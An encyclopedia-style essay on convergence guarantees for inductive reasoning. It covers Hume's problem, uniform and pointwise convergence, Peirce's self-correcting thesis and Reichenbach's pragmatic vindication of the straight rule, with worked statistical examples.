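# Convergence Guarantees for Self-Correcting Inductive Methods

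## What it means for a method to converge on the truth

A convergence guarantee is a proof that, under certain assumptions, a method of drawing conclusions from evidence must eventually reach the truth as the evidence grows without end. Philosophers use such proofs to justify inductive reasoning, which draws conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the idea its classic form in the late nineteenth century, when he argued that induction corrects its own errors if inquirers persist in it. Hans Reichenbach rebuilt the argument in the 1930s, and since the 1960s philosophers and computer scientists have developed it into a body of theorems. Critics such as the philosopher of science Larry Laudan object that nobody has proved that the kinds of reasoning scientists mostly rely on are self-correcting.

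### Hume's problem

David Hume set out the underlying difficulty in 1748 in *Sceptical Doubts Concerning the Operations of the Understanding*. People whom bread has nourished expect the next loaf to nourish them too, and Hume asked what argument takes them from the past loaves to the next one. Pure logic cannot supply it, because a loaf that looks the same and fails to nourish involves no contradiction. Experience cannot supply it either, because every argument from experience relies on the assumption that the future will resemble the past, which is the point in question. Concluding that inductive inferences have no justification takes one more premise, that an inference lacks justification unless a chain of reasoning leads from its premises to its conclusion. The reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* makes this premise explicit.

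Defenders of convergence guarantees concede that the next case may always break the pattern, but they assess the method that produced a conclusion by where it leads in the end. In *Convergence to the Truth*, Lin (2024) calls this tradition convergentism and stresses that inquirers can assess a method from their own point of view, without knowing which possible world is the actual one. They check whether the method reaches the truth in every world compatible with what they do not doubt, so a method that merely happens to work in the actual world does not pass.

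### The ravens

The standard example is an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black and examines ravens one at a time. The three terms needed to describe it are slightly adapted from Schulte's *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference* (2005).

A *data stream* is the unending sequence of observations that the ornithologist would make if her inquiry never stopped. The sequence is hypothetical, so the definition doesn't require her inquiry to go on forever.

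An inquirer's *background assumptions* are what she takes for granted, and they determine which data streams count as possible. In Lin's version of the raven example, she assumes that either all ravens are black or a non-black one will eventually turn up.

An *inductive method* is a rule that assigns an output to any finite body of evidence. For the ravens, the output is "yes", "no" or a question mark for suspended judgment; in other problems it may be an estimate or a probability. The rule can be anything from a statistical formula or a computer program to an expert's hunches, provided that the same evidence always yields the same output.

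In one possible world, every raven is black. In each of the others, the first non-black raven appears at observation 1, 2, 3, and so on without limit.

The best guarantee the ornithologist could hope for would tell her in advance how many ravens are enough. Lin contrasts it with a weaker one:

- *Uniform convergence*: there is a number n such that, in every possible world, the method's output is correct from observation n onwards.
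- *Pointwise convergence*: in every possible world, there is a number n such that the method's output is correct from observation n onwards.

The two sentences differ only in the order of "there is" and "every". In symbols, the uniform version begins ∃n∀w and the pointwise version ∀w∃n, where w ranges over possible worlds. The same difference separates "there is a date by which every borrower will have repaid" from "every borrower will have repaid by some date". With ten borrowers the two statements are equivalent, because everyone will have repaid by the latest of the ten dates, but with infinitely many borrowers there may be no latest date. Likewise, the two modes of convergence can differ only when the background assumptions leave infinitely many worlds open, as they do in the raven example.

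No method converges uniformly on the raven question. For any method and any number n, there is a possible world where all ravens are black and another where the first n ravens are black and raven n+1 is white. After n observations, the ornithologist has the same evidence in both worlds, so the method gives the same output in both. "Yes" is wrong in the second world, "no" is wrong in the first, and a question mark is correct in neither. Since n could be any number, no fixed number of observations guarantees a correct answer in every world.

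If the ornithologist also knew that any non-black raven must show up among the first hundred, a hundred observations would settle whether all ravens are black in every possible world, because the evidence and the assumption would together entail the answer. In general, when a method is correct after n observations in every possible world, its output is true in every world that fits those observations, which is what entailment means. A uniform guarantee of exact truth is therefore available only when n observations make induction unnecessary, which excludes the cases Hume's problem concerns.

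A method can, by contrast, achieve pointwise convergence by outputting "yes" as long as every observed raven is black and switching permanently to "no" at the first exception. Its output is correct from the first observation if all ravens are black, and from observation k if the first non-black raven appears at observation k. Every world falls under one of these two cases, so the method converges in all of them, though k has no upper bound.

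A sceptic who refuses to go beyond what the evidence entails does worse by this standard. She answers "no" if a white raven appears and otherwise suspends judgment, so she never makes a mistake. But if all ravens are black, she never gives the right answer, however long she looks. Schulte objects only to this failure. He does not accuse her of overlooking the uniformity of nature, and he grants that the next raven could be white.

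Whether the complaint should move the ornithologist depends on how much she values reaching the truth compared with avoiding error. William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), treated these as separate goals and argued that a rule of thinking is irrational if it would absolutely prevent a person from acknowledging certain truths even if they were really there. The sceptic's rule would do this. James was defending religious belief, however, and thought it wise to suspend judgment on most scientific questions, where deciding early matters little. His argument does not by itself refute an ornithologist who would rather have no opinion than risk a false one, but it does show that she gives something up by being cautious, since no method can both avoid every possible error and reach "all ravens are black" when that is true.

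### Questions about chance

Even pointwise convergence is too strong a requirement for many questions about chances. Suppose the question is what a coin's bias is, meaning its probability of landing heads. A fair coin lands heads three times in a row with probability 0.125, and a coin with a bias of 0.7 does so with probability 0.343. A longer run of heads would favour the second coin more strongly without ruling out the first. Genin and Kelly (2017) point out in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* that a random sample is often logically compatible with every hypothesis under consideration, whereas a single white raven refutes "all ravens are black". A fair coin could even land heads forever. A method that sees only the tosses would then give the same answers as it would for a two-headed coin, so it could not converge to the truth about both.

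Statisticians therefore allow a method to fail on some data streams, provided that such streams are improbable enough. A possible world now fixes the bias of the coin and leaves the data stream to chance. There are two usual standards:

- *Convergence with probability one*: in every possible world, the data streams on which the method converges to the truth have a total probability of one. The fair coin that lands heads forever no longer counts against the method, since that stream has probability zero.
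- *Statistical consistency*: for any margin of error ε above zero and any probability 1 − δ below one, there is in every possible world a sample size from which on the method's estimate lies within ε of the truth with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

Statistical consistency is a weaker requirement than convergence with probability one. Suppose a method's estimate after toss m is badly wrong with probability 1/m, independently of its other errors. The method is consistent because its chance of a bad error approaches zero. But with probability one it makes infinitely many bad errors, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

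The margin of error is needed because a method can never hit most biases exactly, though it can come as close to them as anyone likes. Only finitely many records are possible after any given number of tosses, so a method can produce only countably many estimates, while there are uncountably many biases between 0 and 1. Peirce used statistical consistency for an urn with an unknown proportion of white balls and the stricter pointwise standard for the question whether the tide will always rise, but he never explained why he switched. Lin's explanation is that inquirers should hold a method to the highest standard that its problem permits, and the urn problem does not permit the pointwise standard.

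The weaker standard sometimes comes with a uniform guarantee, though only a probabilistic one. If the tosses are independent, Chebyshev's inequality implies that the observed frequency of heads after n tosses misses the bias by ε or more with probability at most 1/(4nε²). Two thousand tosses are therefore enough to come within 0.05 of the true bias with probability at least 95%, whatever the bias is.

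The uniform guarantee disappears when the question is whether the coin is *exactly* fair, because the raven proof then applies in statistical form. Genin and Kelly show that a method that very probably answers "fair" when the coin is fair will also very probably answer "fair" when the bias is close enough to one half. For any sample size there are biases that close. A pointwise guarantee is still possible if the method answers "fair" after n tosses whenever the frequency of heads lies within n^(−1/4) of one half. This margin shrinks slowly enough that a fair coin's frequency falls inside it with a probability that approaches one, and it eventually excludes the frequency of every other coin. That can take many tosses. The margin is 0.1 after 10,000 tosses and reaches 0.05 only after 160,000, so until about then the method will usually call a coin with a bias of 0.55 fair.

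### No bell tolls

If all ravens are in fact black, the ornithologist who generalizes is right from the first bird and will never change her answer. But she cannot know that she is right, because at every stage she would have seen the same evidence if the next raven were white. James wrote that "no bell in us tolls" when we have the truth in our grasp. He distinguished absolutists, who think that people can know when they have attained the truth, from empiricists, who think that people can attain it without infallibly knowing when. A pointwise guarantee is empiricist in this sense, since it ensures that a method will reach the truth but not that anyone will know when it has.

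Given her background assumptions, the ornithologist can still prove that her method will settle on the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) distinguishes this certainty about the method from certainty about the current answer, which she may never have. A uniform guarantee would give her both, because it would specify a number of observations, n, after which she could stop and be sure of her answer. A white raven would also settle the raven question for good, though no finite number of black ravens would. No finite number of tosses can prove whether a coin is fair.

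### Three questions to ask of a guarantee

A convergence guarantee holds only over a specified set of possible worlds. The raven proof assumed that a non-black raven, if there is one, would eventually be observed. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, drops this assumption and calls the result the hard raven problem. The possible worlds now include one where all ravens are black and another where a white raven exists but is never observed. The data streams are identical, so any method gives the same outputs in both worlds and converges to the truth in at most one. Pointwise convergence is therefore impossible, even though the method and the observations are the same as before. The guarantee for the coin similarly depends on the assumption that the tosses are independent.

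Whether a method converges on the truth depends on what counts as success. Schulte deals with the hidden raven by counting "all ravens are black" as correct if it fits everything that would ever be observed. This restores the guarantee, but it no longer covers ravens that nobody will see. Similarly, a guarantee for estimates means only that the estimate will be close to the true value with high probability, which is not enough for someone who wants to know whether a coin is exactly fair.

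A pointwise guarantee sets no limit on how long a method may take to converge. A method that answers "no" through the first million black ravens, and only then begins to generalize, converges in every world just as the ornithologist's method does. To exclude it, learning theorists add further requirements, such as never abandoning a true answer.

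## Peirce's claim that inquiry corrects its own errors

Peirce's *self-correcting thesis* is the claim that induction deserves trust because continued use of it corrects the errors it leads to. He stated it most fully around 1905 (*Collected Papers*, volume 2, paragraph 769). He wrote that the "true guarantee of the validity of induction" is that anyone who persists in it long enough will correct any error about future experience it has temporarily led them into. He denied that this follows by deductive necessity, because induction never uses all the facts of experience. But he thought induction was "manifestly adequate" to the task, provided that inquirers also framed hypotheses and deduced predictions from them.

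### How the thesis grew

Peirce worked on this idea for about forty years, and it changed over that time. The dates of the texts matter because the editors of the *Collected Papers* often built a single entry from passages written in very different periods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* warns.

Peirce gave an early version of this claim in his Lowell Lectures of 1866. In a passage that Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Information Comprehension x Extension Selection 6* (2016) reproduces, he argued that a whole tends to resemble parts of it taken at random, so true scientific inferences slightly outnumber false ones. He reasoned that false conclusions err in opposite directions and cancel out, while the slight tendency towards truth always points the same way and accumulates.

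Peirce, in *The Probability of Induction* (1878), then asked whether an inductive conclusion can have a probability at all. He took probability to be the frequency of favourable cases among all cases, whereas some writers treated it as a degree of belief. On his view "60% of the balls in this urn are white" has no probability, because there is only one such urn and the statement is either true of it or false. He remarked that an arrangement of nature could have a probability only if universes were "as plenty as blackberries" and people could draw a sample of them from a bag. People use a method of inference many times, however, so it can succeed more or less often. In an 1883 essay he therefore wrote that his theory assigned no probability to a conclusion and stated only how often a form of inference would lead to the truth. In the same essay he called induction's tendency to correct itself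 "the marvel of it".

In these texts the central case of induction was reasoning from a sample to a population, but in a lecture of 1898 Peirce credited "inquiry of every type" with "the vital power of self-correction and of growth". By 1901 he divided inquiry into three stages. An inquirer first guesses at a hypothesis that would explain the facts (*abduction*), then draws predictions from it (deduction), and finally tests it by experiment, which he now called induction. He claimed that induction must lead to true knowledge in the long run, in the existing world or "any imaginable world whatsoever".

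Two formulations from the next two years are just as sweeping. In 1902 he wrote that an inquirer who persistently applies the method to a problem must in the long run converge on the truth, though irregularly (2.775). In his Harvard lectures of 1903 he described induction as testing a theory, and said that the result may be wrong at any stage but that further testing must correct the error (5.145). In *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903) he proposed to define inductive reasoning as reasoning by a method that must reach the truth or converge on it. This definition makes the thesis true by stipulation and leaves open which actual methods count as inductive.

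Bakalis (2010), in *Philosophical and Historical Dimensions of Charles S. Peirce's Self-Corrective Thesis (SCT)*, says that Peirce widened the thesis over time. In his early papers, Peirce held that only induction corrects itself. From 1903, he held that abduction, deduction and induction do so together. Bakalis defends the later version, but the mathematics that made the thesis attractive applies to the earlier one.

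### Drawing balls from an urn

Suppose 60% of the balls in an urn are white. An inquirer who does not know this draws balls at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. She estimates that the proportion of white balls in the urn is the same as the proportion she has drawn so far, a method Reichenbach later called the *straight rule*.

If a white ball counts as 1 and a black ball as 0, each draw has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The proportion of white balls in n independent draws has a variance of 0.24/n. The square root of this variance, the standard error, measures how far the sample proportion typically lies from the true one. After 100 draws it is about 0.049, and about 95% of samples have a proportion between 0.50 and 0.70. After 10,000 draws it is about 0.0049, and the range shrinks to between 0.59 and 0.61. A hundred times as many draws therefore make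 the estimate ten times as precise.

Suppose that the first 100 draws yield only 48 white balls, 12 fewer than the average for such samples. If exactly 60% of the next 9,900 are white, the total is 48 + 5,940 = 5,988, and the estimate is 0.5988. The inquirer is still 12 white balls short, but the shortfall now lowers the estimate by 0.0012 instead of 0.12. Peirce's image of errors that neutralize one another is a little misleading here, because a large number of ordinary draws dilutes an early error even if no opposite error occurs.

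The law of large numbers is the general theorem behind this example. *Peirce's convergence theory of truth redux* (Liszka, 2019) distinguishes two versions. Jacob Bernoulli's, from 1713, implies that the straight rule is statistically consistent, and Émile Borel's, from 1909, implies that its estimate converges to the true ratio with probability one. Peirce asserted Borel's stronger result in 1901, before Borel proved it. He called it "morally certain" that the estimate would approach the true ratio indefinitely, and explained that he meant a probability of one. He also saw that nobody can say in advance after which draw the estimate will stay within a given distance of the true ratio.

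The percentages describe how often the method is right, not how probable a particular conclusion is. After 100 draws, the standard error is at most 0.05, whatever the urn contains. Someone who always concludes that the true proportion lies within 0.1 of the observed one will therefore be right about 95% of the time or more. Peirce claimed this much for induction in 1883 but refused to call any single conclusion 95% probable.

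### Two conditions on the sample

Peirce attached two conditions to the guarantee and complained that reasoners very often violate both of them.

Peirce required, first, that the sample be random, meaning that the method of drawing it would in the long run produce every possible collection of the same size equally often. The 95% figure is a share of the possible samples, and it becomes a rate of success only if each of them comes up equally often. If the white balls were twice as likely to be drawn as the black ones, the observed proportion would converge on 1.2/(1.2 + 0.4) = 0.75, and further draws would make the inquirer more confident of this wrong answer.

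Peirce argued that a limited bias of this kind makes the conclusion less determinate without destroying it, particularly when the observed proportion is close to zero or one. For example, suppose the inquirer knows only that one colour may be up to twice as easy to draw as the other. If the long-run proportion of white balls she draws is 0.75, she draws three white balls for every black one. The true ratio then lies between 1.5 and 6 to one, and the true proportion between 0.60 and 0.86. If she instead observes 0.99, the true proportion lies between 0.980 and 0.995.

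The other condition is *predesignation*, which requires the inquirer to name the property she is testing before she looks at the sample. Peirce followed this rule when he examined whether the digit 5 occurs by chance in the decimal expansion of π, noting that he had picked the digit before looking. He expected about 35 fives in each half of the first 700 places and found 33 and 28, which he considered close enough to chance.

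Mayo (2005), in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, gives an example of researchers ignoring the rule. They compare women who receive hormone replacement therapy with women who do not, look at 20 measures of health, and test only the one where the treated women do strikingly better. Each test has a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. If the 20 measures are independent and the therapy does nothing, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The single reported success looks like strong evidence, although the procedure would produce one more often than not even if the therapy did nothing.

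### Crude, qualitative and quantitative induction

In 1901 Peirce divided inductions into three kinds, though he hesitated to publish the division because he had not checked it thoroughly. By 1908 he was calling them crude, qualitative and quantitative. Drawing from an urn is the standard example of quantitative induction, which estimates a ratio and gradually corrects the estimate.

*Crude induction* is concluding that something always or never happens because no exception has been observed so far. Peirce's example is an ancient Greek who comes to the Bay of Biscay knowing nothing of tides, sees the sea rise every half-day, and concludes that it will do so forever. If the tide ever skips a half-day, he will find out, provided that he watches without a break, since the exception might occur while he is away. The correction would also come without warning. Peirce therefore held that the Greek's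 conclusion is exactly as justified after a dozen observations as after one, or even none.

Peirce considered crude induction the weakest kind of argument. His example of its failure in *A Neglected Argument* (1908) is the scientific opinion that no stones fall from the sky, which collapsed towards the end of the eighteenth century. He wrote in *A Neglected Argument Early Drafts* (1908) that a crude conclusion is of little use if people take it loosely, but that a single experience may refute it if they take it strictly.

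*Qualitative induction* tests a hypothesis by checking a selection of the predictions that follow from it. Peirce illustrated it with the kinetic theory of gases, which at first described a gas as tiny spheres that occasionally collide. Physicists later revised the theory to treat the forces between molecules as mainly attractive, and the molecules as systems rather than spheres that take up an appreciable part of the space. Peirce expected errors in such theories to emerge gradually, through surprising facts that could still be reconciled with the theory, until these accumulated and forced a change. He therefore thought an inquirer should conclude only that a well-tested theory closely resembles the truth.

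The law of large numbers covers only quantitative induction. Crude induction has a simpler guarantee, proved for the ravens in the previous section, which assumes that any exception will eventually be observed. Neither proof extends to qualitative induction, and Peirce himself explained why the law of large numbers does not. Predictions can't be counted as units the way balls can, since one may be more detailed or more significant than another, and no one can weigh them exactly. The predictions that scientists test are therefore not strictly a random sample of all those that follow from a theory. Yet in 1908 he claimed that in both qualitative and quantitative induction, the error would eventually fall below any given degree and stay there. This claim has a precise meaning for the urn, but Peirce supplied no measure of error for a theory of gases.

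A further difficulty is that a test can refute a theory without supplying a better one. Peirce accepted that induction contributes no new ideas and at most corrects a ratio or slightly modifies a hypothesis. New theories come from abduction, which he described as "nothing but guessing". He held that inquirers must hope to hit on the true explanation after finitely many guesses, just as a general who has to capture a position or see his country ruined must assume that he can capture it. He supported this hope with the claim that, on fundamental questions, scientists had seldom needed more than two or three good hypotheses before finding the right one. But past success at guessing supports only an inductive generalization, not a proof that the guesses will converge. Laudan's objection that self-correction was never shown for theories starts from this gap.

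### Correcting the premises

In the 1898 lecture, Peirce compared reasoning to a method of computing the cube root of 2, which is about 1.25992. The method starts a column with any three numbers. Each new number is three times the sum of the previous two, plus the number before those two. Dividing a number by the next one and adding 1 gives better and better approximations to the root. Starting from 0, 0, 1, the column continues 3, 12, 46, 177, 681, and 177/681 + 1 is about 1.25991. If someone writes 64 by mistake for 46, the next numbers are 231, 897, 3,448 and 13,266. The last two again give about 1.25991, even though nobody noticed the mistake.

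He continued at 5.575 that good reasoning "not only corrects its conclusions, it even corrects its premises". He knew this from practice, having worked for the US Coast and Geodetic Survey for more than thirty years. An astronomer's catalogue gives the position of an important star far more accurately than the observations used to calculate it. If each observation typically has an independent error of one second of arc, the average of 25 typically has an error of a fifth of a second. A single observation may be closer by luck, but nobody can tell which one. The astronomer can then compare the observations with the catalogue to see how far off each one was.

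Averaging removes only errors that vary from one observation to the next. If a telescope always points slightly too far east, the average of its readings will also be too far east. Peirce's census example, at 5.576, shows how an inquirer can discover such a systematic error. Someone constructing a mortality table from census returns finds that far more men give their age as 21 than as 20. This is suspicious because people who misstate their age normally prefer round numbers. Peirce's explanation was that the young find it advantageous to seem older, and the old to seem younger.

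A statistician can then correct the figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she estimates from neighbouring ages that there are about 1,000 men in each year of age, but 850 report being 20 and 1,150 report being 21. She can infer that about 150 of the men who say they are 21 are really 20, and the revised table is more accurate than the original returns. But her correction also assumes that the true numbers change smoothly from age to age and that young men have a motive to exaggerate their age. She can test these assumptions against further data, but she cannot test all her assumptions at once.

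Peirce thought that deductive reasoning also corrects its errors, but less surely or less swiftly than induction. He observed at 5.580 that a person who adds a column of figures up and then down is doing what an inquirer does when she enlarges a sample. His study of π later provided an unintended example. The only calculation of π to 700 places available in 1901 was William Shanks's, which goes wrong at the 528th place, and nobody discovered the mistake until the 1940s.

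### Whether the thesis is true by definition

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce identified the truth with the opinion that all inquirers are "fated" to share in the end. If this is a definition, it could make the self-correcting thesis trivial. Inquiry would lead to the truth only because "truth" means whatever inquiry leads to, and no outcome would count as a failure.

There is a good textual case that Peirce was a realist who meant something more. In 1877 he had written that there are real things whose characters do not depend on our opinions about them, and that they affect our senses according to regular laws. His example in the 1878 essay, measuring the speed of light, fits this view. Investigators use the transits of Venus, the eclipses of Jupiter's moons or experiments on the ground. Their results differ at first but converge as each investigator perfects his method.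 On a realist reading the results agree because light has a certain speed, so agreement is evidence of success but does not constitute it. This reading fits less well with Peirce's statement in the same essay that reality is independent of what any finite number of people think, but not necessarily of thought in general.

The dispute makes no difference to the urn example, because 60% of the balls are white whether or not anyone counts them, and the proof uses no definition of truth. It does matter for theories, because if their truth is independent of inquiry, the claim that inquiry will reach that truth is substantive and needs its own argument.

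Liszka believes that the law of large numbers proves that inquiry can converge on the truth. He opposes Cheryl Misak and Christopher Hookway, who on his account treat convergence as a hope that guides inquiry. W. V. Quine had objected that a limit presupposes a notion of "nearer than", which is defined for numbers but not for theories. Liszka replies that Peirce ascribed convergence to the method of testing, not to the succession of theories. Peirce did write that the truth of a theory consists largely in the verification of every perceptual prediction from it (2.775). Scientists might then estimate what proportion of a theory's predictions come true, just as they estimate the proportion of white balls. But this requires counting the predictions and sampling them at random, and Peirce had denied in 1901 that this can be done. Liszka's reply therefore answers Quine's objection for ratios but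 not for theories.

### Hidden powers and the uniformity of nature

Even for the urn, the guarantee holds only if the draws are random, and a sceptic can ask how anyone knows that they are. Peirce conceded in 1883 that a man who draws at random knows only that he tried to follow a certain rule. He also granted that in a game of rouge et noir, a devil might look at each card before the dealer turned it and influence the player's decision to bet, so that the player won far more or far less than half of his bets. Peirce answered that such a devil would equally upset a deductive calculation of how often the player should win, so induction is no worse off than deduction. He assumed only that "the supernal powers withhold their hands" and that nothing mysterious interferes with chance.

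John Stuart Mill had based induction on the stronger assumption that nature is uniform, which Peirce attacked in *The Order of Nature* (1878). Mill's assumption is about the things being studied, whereas Peirce's is about how the inquirer selects them. The sample proportion will converge on the true one however haphazardly the urn was filled, because the randomness lies in the drawing. Peirce also believed that inquirers could detect interference unless it was overwhelming. Samples selected by different methods will probably go wrong in different ways, so if they yield nearly the same ratio, that ratio is presumably close to the true one. Mayo supports him with the example of a scale that gives correct readings for objects of known weight. It should work equally well for unknown weights, unless a demon adjusts it according to what the user knows.

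Peirce's assumption nevertheless concerns cases that nobody has observed. An inquirer can reach any ball in an urn, but she cannot include tomorrow's loaves of bread in today's sample. Peirce faced this problem in 1901, when he discussed a die that people will go on throwing for a long time. He supposed that inquirers had "in some way, no matter how" become assured that their throws would resemble a random sample of all future throws, and he put off the question of how they could know this. Hume's problem concerns this assurance. Peirce's claim that induction must succeed in any imaginable world is also too strong by his own standards, since we can imagine a world where a sufficiently powerful devil makes induction fail.

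A series of future events may have no definite proportion for the inquirer to find. In 1900 Peirce considered measuring the distance to a fire about three miles away by laying a yardstick end to end about 5,280 times. Experience suggests that repeated measurements would cluster more and more closely around one number, but he admitted that the clustering might begin to weaken after perhaps a billion trials. He wrote that it was "our hope" that there is a value which all the results would approach without limit.

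## Reichenbach's argument that induction succeeds if any method can

Peirce could only hope that repeated measurements converge on a value. Hans Reichenbach (1891–1953), a German philosopher of science, tried to justify induction without relying on this hope. He argued that if a series of events has a long-run frequency, the straight rule will find it, and that if it has none, no method will. Philosophers call this kind of argument a *vindication*. It shows that a method will reach a goal if the goal is attainable, but not that it is attainable.

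In his doctoral thesis of 1915, Reichenbach held that people have causal knowledge independently of experience. *Hans Reichenbach's Probability Logic* traces his change of mind to Einstein. Kant had claimed to prove that space must be Euclidean, and relativity theory suggested that it was not, so Reichenbach stopped trusting truths about the world that supposedly need no evidence. He therefore could not simply assume that nature is uniform in order to justify induction, and he accepted Hume's argument that experience cannot establish this without circularity.

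### The patient and the bet

Hume assumed that to justify an inductive inference is to show that its conclusion is true. Reichenbach rejected this assumption in *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, an excerpt from his 1938 book *Experience and Prediction*. He compared the inquirer to a gravely ill man whose physician does not know whether an operation will save him, but knows that if there is any remedy, it is an operation. The man has a good reason to have the operation, though no reason to believe it will work. Reichenbach admitted that the physician's knowledge comes from induction, so the story illustrates only the form of the reasoning. To justify induction, he needed a proof that does not rely on past experience.

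"Foreseeing the future" is too vague an aim for a proof, so Reichenbach replaced it with finding series of events whose frequency converges towards a limit. On his view, a probability is such a limit, and Hume's bread example is the special case where the limit is 1.

An inquirer who has seen an event in 60% of cases should then *posit* that the frequency will stay near 60%. Reichenbach, in *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, defined a posit as a statement that people treat as true without knowing whether it is, as a gambler does when he lays a bet. If an event has a frequency of 5/6, it makes sense to bet on it each time, because 5/6 of such bets succeed. But someone who bets that a frequency will persist usually doesn't know how often bets of that kind succeed. She could examine many similar series to find out, but she would then have to bet that the frequency she found among them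 will persist too. However many times she repeats this step, her last bet is what Reichenbach called a blind posit.

His argument that it is nevertheless her best bet has three premises:

1. Either the frequency has a limit or it does not.
2. If it has a limit, the straight rule will find it.
3. If it has no limit, no method will find one.

### Why the straight rule finds the limit

Let fₙ be the frequency of an event in the first n observations. The limit of fₙ is p if, for every ε > 0, there is a number N such that fₙ lies within ε of p for all n ≥ N.

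The straight rule's estimate after n observations is fₙ. So for any margin ε, there is a number N such that the estimate stays within ε of p from the Nth observation on. This completes the proof, which is little more than the definition of a limit with "estimate" in place of "frequency".

The same reasoning covers Reichenbach's prediction that the frequency will stay within some margin δ of its present value. From some N onwards, every fₙ lies within δ/2 of p, so any two of these frequencies differ by less than δ, and every prediction the inquirer makes from then on is true. Her earlier predictions may fail. *The Problem of Induction*, Psillos and Stergiou's article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a coin that lands heads, heads, tails, tails. After three tosses the frequency of heads is 2/3, and with a margin of 0.05 the inquirer predicts that it will stay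 between about 0.62 and 0.72. The fourth toss brings it down to 0.5, so she has to make a new prediction. Reichenbach, like Peirce before him, called the procedure self-corrective for this reason.

Unlike Peirce, Reichenbach does not need the observations to be random or independent, because he aims only to find the limiting frequency in the sequence of draws. For the urn whose white balls are twice as easy to draw, the straight rule's estimate of 0.75 is the correct frequency of white draws, even though it is not the proportion of white balls in the urn.

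The guarantee is pointwise, so it sets no single bound on how long convergence takes across sequences. After a million successes in a million trials, every later trial might be a failure, and the limit would be zero. To address this kind of worry, Reichenbach introduced the *practical limit*, which a sequence has if it shows convergence within a number of observations that people can make. A sequence can have a practical limit if it settles down for a few centuries and then diverges, but not if it settles down only after a billion years. People need practical limits to make decisions, but they still cannot know in advance that a given sequence has one.

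### A sequence without a limit

Some sequences have no limiting frequency at all. Suppose that the observations come in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, alternately all ones and all zeros:

| Latest block | Observations so far | Ones so far | Frequency of ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 one | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 zeros | 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 4 ones | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 8 zeros | 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 16 ones | 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
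| 32 zeros | 63 | 21 | 0.333 |
| 64 ones | 127 | 85 | 0.669 |

Each block is longer than all the previous blocks together, so it is always long enough to bring the frequency back. Every block of zeros lowers it to exactly 1/3, and every block of ones raises it to slightly more than 2/3. The straight rule's estimate keeps moving between these values forever, and no other rule can find the limit either, because the frequency has none.

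This sequence is nevertheless very orderly. An inquirer who compares each observation with the one before finds only 9 changes in the first 1,023 observations, so about 99% of observations repeat their predecessor, and the frequency of repetition has the limit 1. Reichenbach could count this as a success, since he called a world predictable if it is ordered enough for people to construct *some* series with a limit. But the straight rule only extrapolates given frequencies. It provides no way to discover that one should count repetitions instead of ones, just as Peirce's induction could be used to test theories but not to invent them.

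Reichenbach thought that an inquirer loses nothing by trying to find a limit, even if there is none. He compared her to a man who wants to fish in an unexplored part of the sea and might as well cast his net. *Grounding Reichenbach's Pragmatic Vindication of Induction* (2017) restates the argument in decision theory, partly by using the principle of dominance, which recommends an option that is never worse than its alternatives and sometimes better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Marc Lange's objection that casting a net may do harm, just as an operation can kill a patient.

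The downside of using induction matters because the inquirer could make no prediction instead. Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*, points out that if nobody can predict a series, someone who suspends judgment at least avoids false beliefs, so induction can do worse than an alternative. He thinks the only way to answer this objection is to appeal to the practical need to make predictions. Reichenbach had made much the same appeal with the example of a driver who wants to turn right and must do something with the wheel. This appeal works for the driver, who has to act, but not for an astronomer who loses nothing by waiting for more data.

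### Rivals that also converge

Many other rules find the limit whenever the straight rule does. Suppose that m of the first n trials succeed, and an inquirer estimates the long-run frequency as

(m + K/2)/(n + K), with K = 1,000,000.

She acts as if she had seen a million trials, half of them successful, before she began. Her estimate differs from the straight rule's by at most K/(2(n + K)), which approaches zero as n grows, so the two estimates have the same limit. But after 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, she estimates the long-run frequency at 501,000/1,001,000, or about 0.5005. Even if every trial succeeds, her estimate doesn't reach 0.99 until she has seen 49 million trials.

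Reichenbach knew of such rules, which he described as adding to the observed frequency a correction cₙ that converges to zero. He conceded that because they exist, the straight rule is not strictly necessary for success. This weakens the comparison with the patient, who has only one possible remedy. With these rules available, the patient has a choice of operations, and the physician can say only that each will eventually work if any does.

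Shaffer (2019), in *Reichenbach, Russell and the Metaphysics of Induction*, quotes Reichenbach's observation that every successful rival to the straight rule must converge with it. Shaffer concludes that the rivals are in a sense parasitic on the straight rule, and Briesen similarly thinks that they work only because they approach it. But when the difference between two estimates approaches zero, each approaches the other, so one could equally say that the straight rule works because it approaches the rule with K = 1,000,000.

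Reichenbach also appealed to simplicity, on the grounds that the straight rule is easier to handle. He called this *descriptive* simplicity, which concerns convenience and has no bearing on truth. Convenience is a reasonable basis for choosing between two rules that give the same advice, just as it is for choosing between metres and feet. But someone deciding whether to rely on a machine that has worked 1,000 times in a row wants to know whether to expect success nearly always or about half the time, and ease of calculation seems a poor reason to prefer either answer.

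His other suggestion was that the straight rule carries the smallest risk. If risk means the largest possible error, this is false. Any limit between 0 and 1 is compatible with 1,000 successes, so the straight rule's estimate of 1 could be wrong by as much as 1, while an estimate of 0.5005 could be wrong by at most 0.5005. By this standard, the best policy would be to ignore the evidence and always estimate 0.5.

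A more sensible measure of risk is the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error), assuming that the trials are independent. For the straight rule after 100 trials, this is at most 0.05, as with Peirce's urn, and it reaches that value when the true probability is one half. The rule (m + 5)/110 has a typical error of 1/22, or about 0.045, whatever the true probability is. So a rival has the smaller worst-case risk by this measure too, though it does less well than the straight rule when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. The comparison depends on independence, which Reichenbach wanted to avoid assuming.

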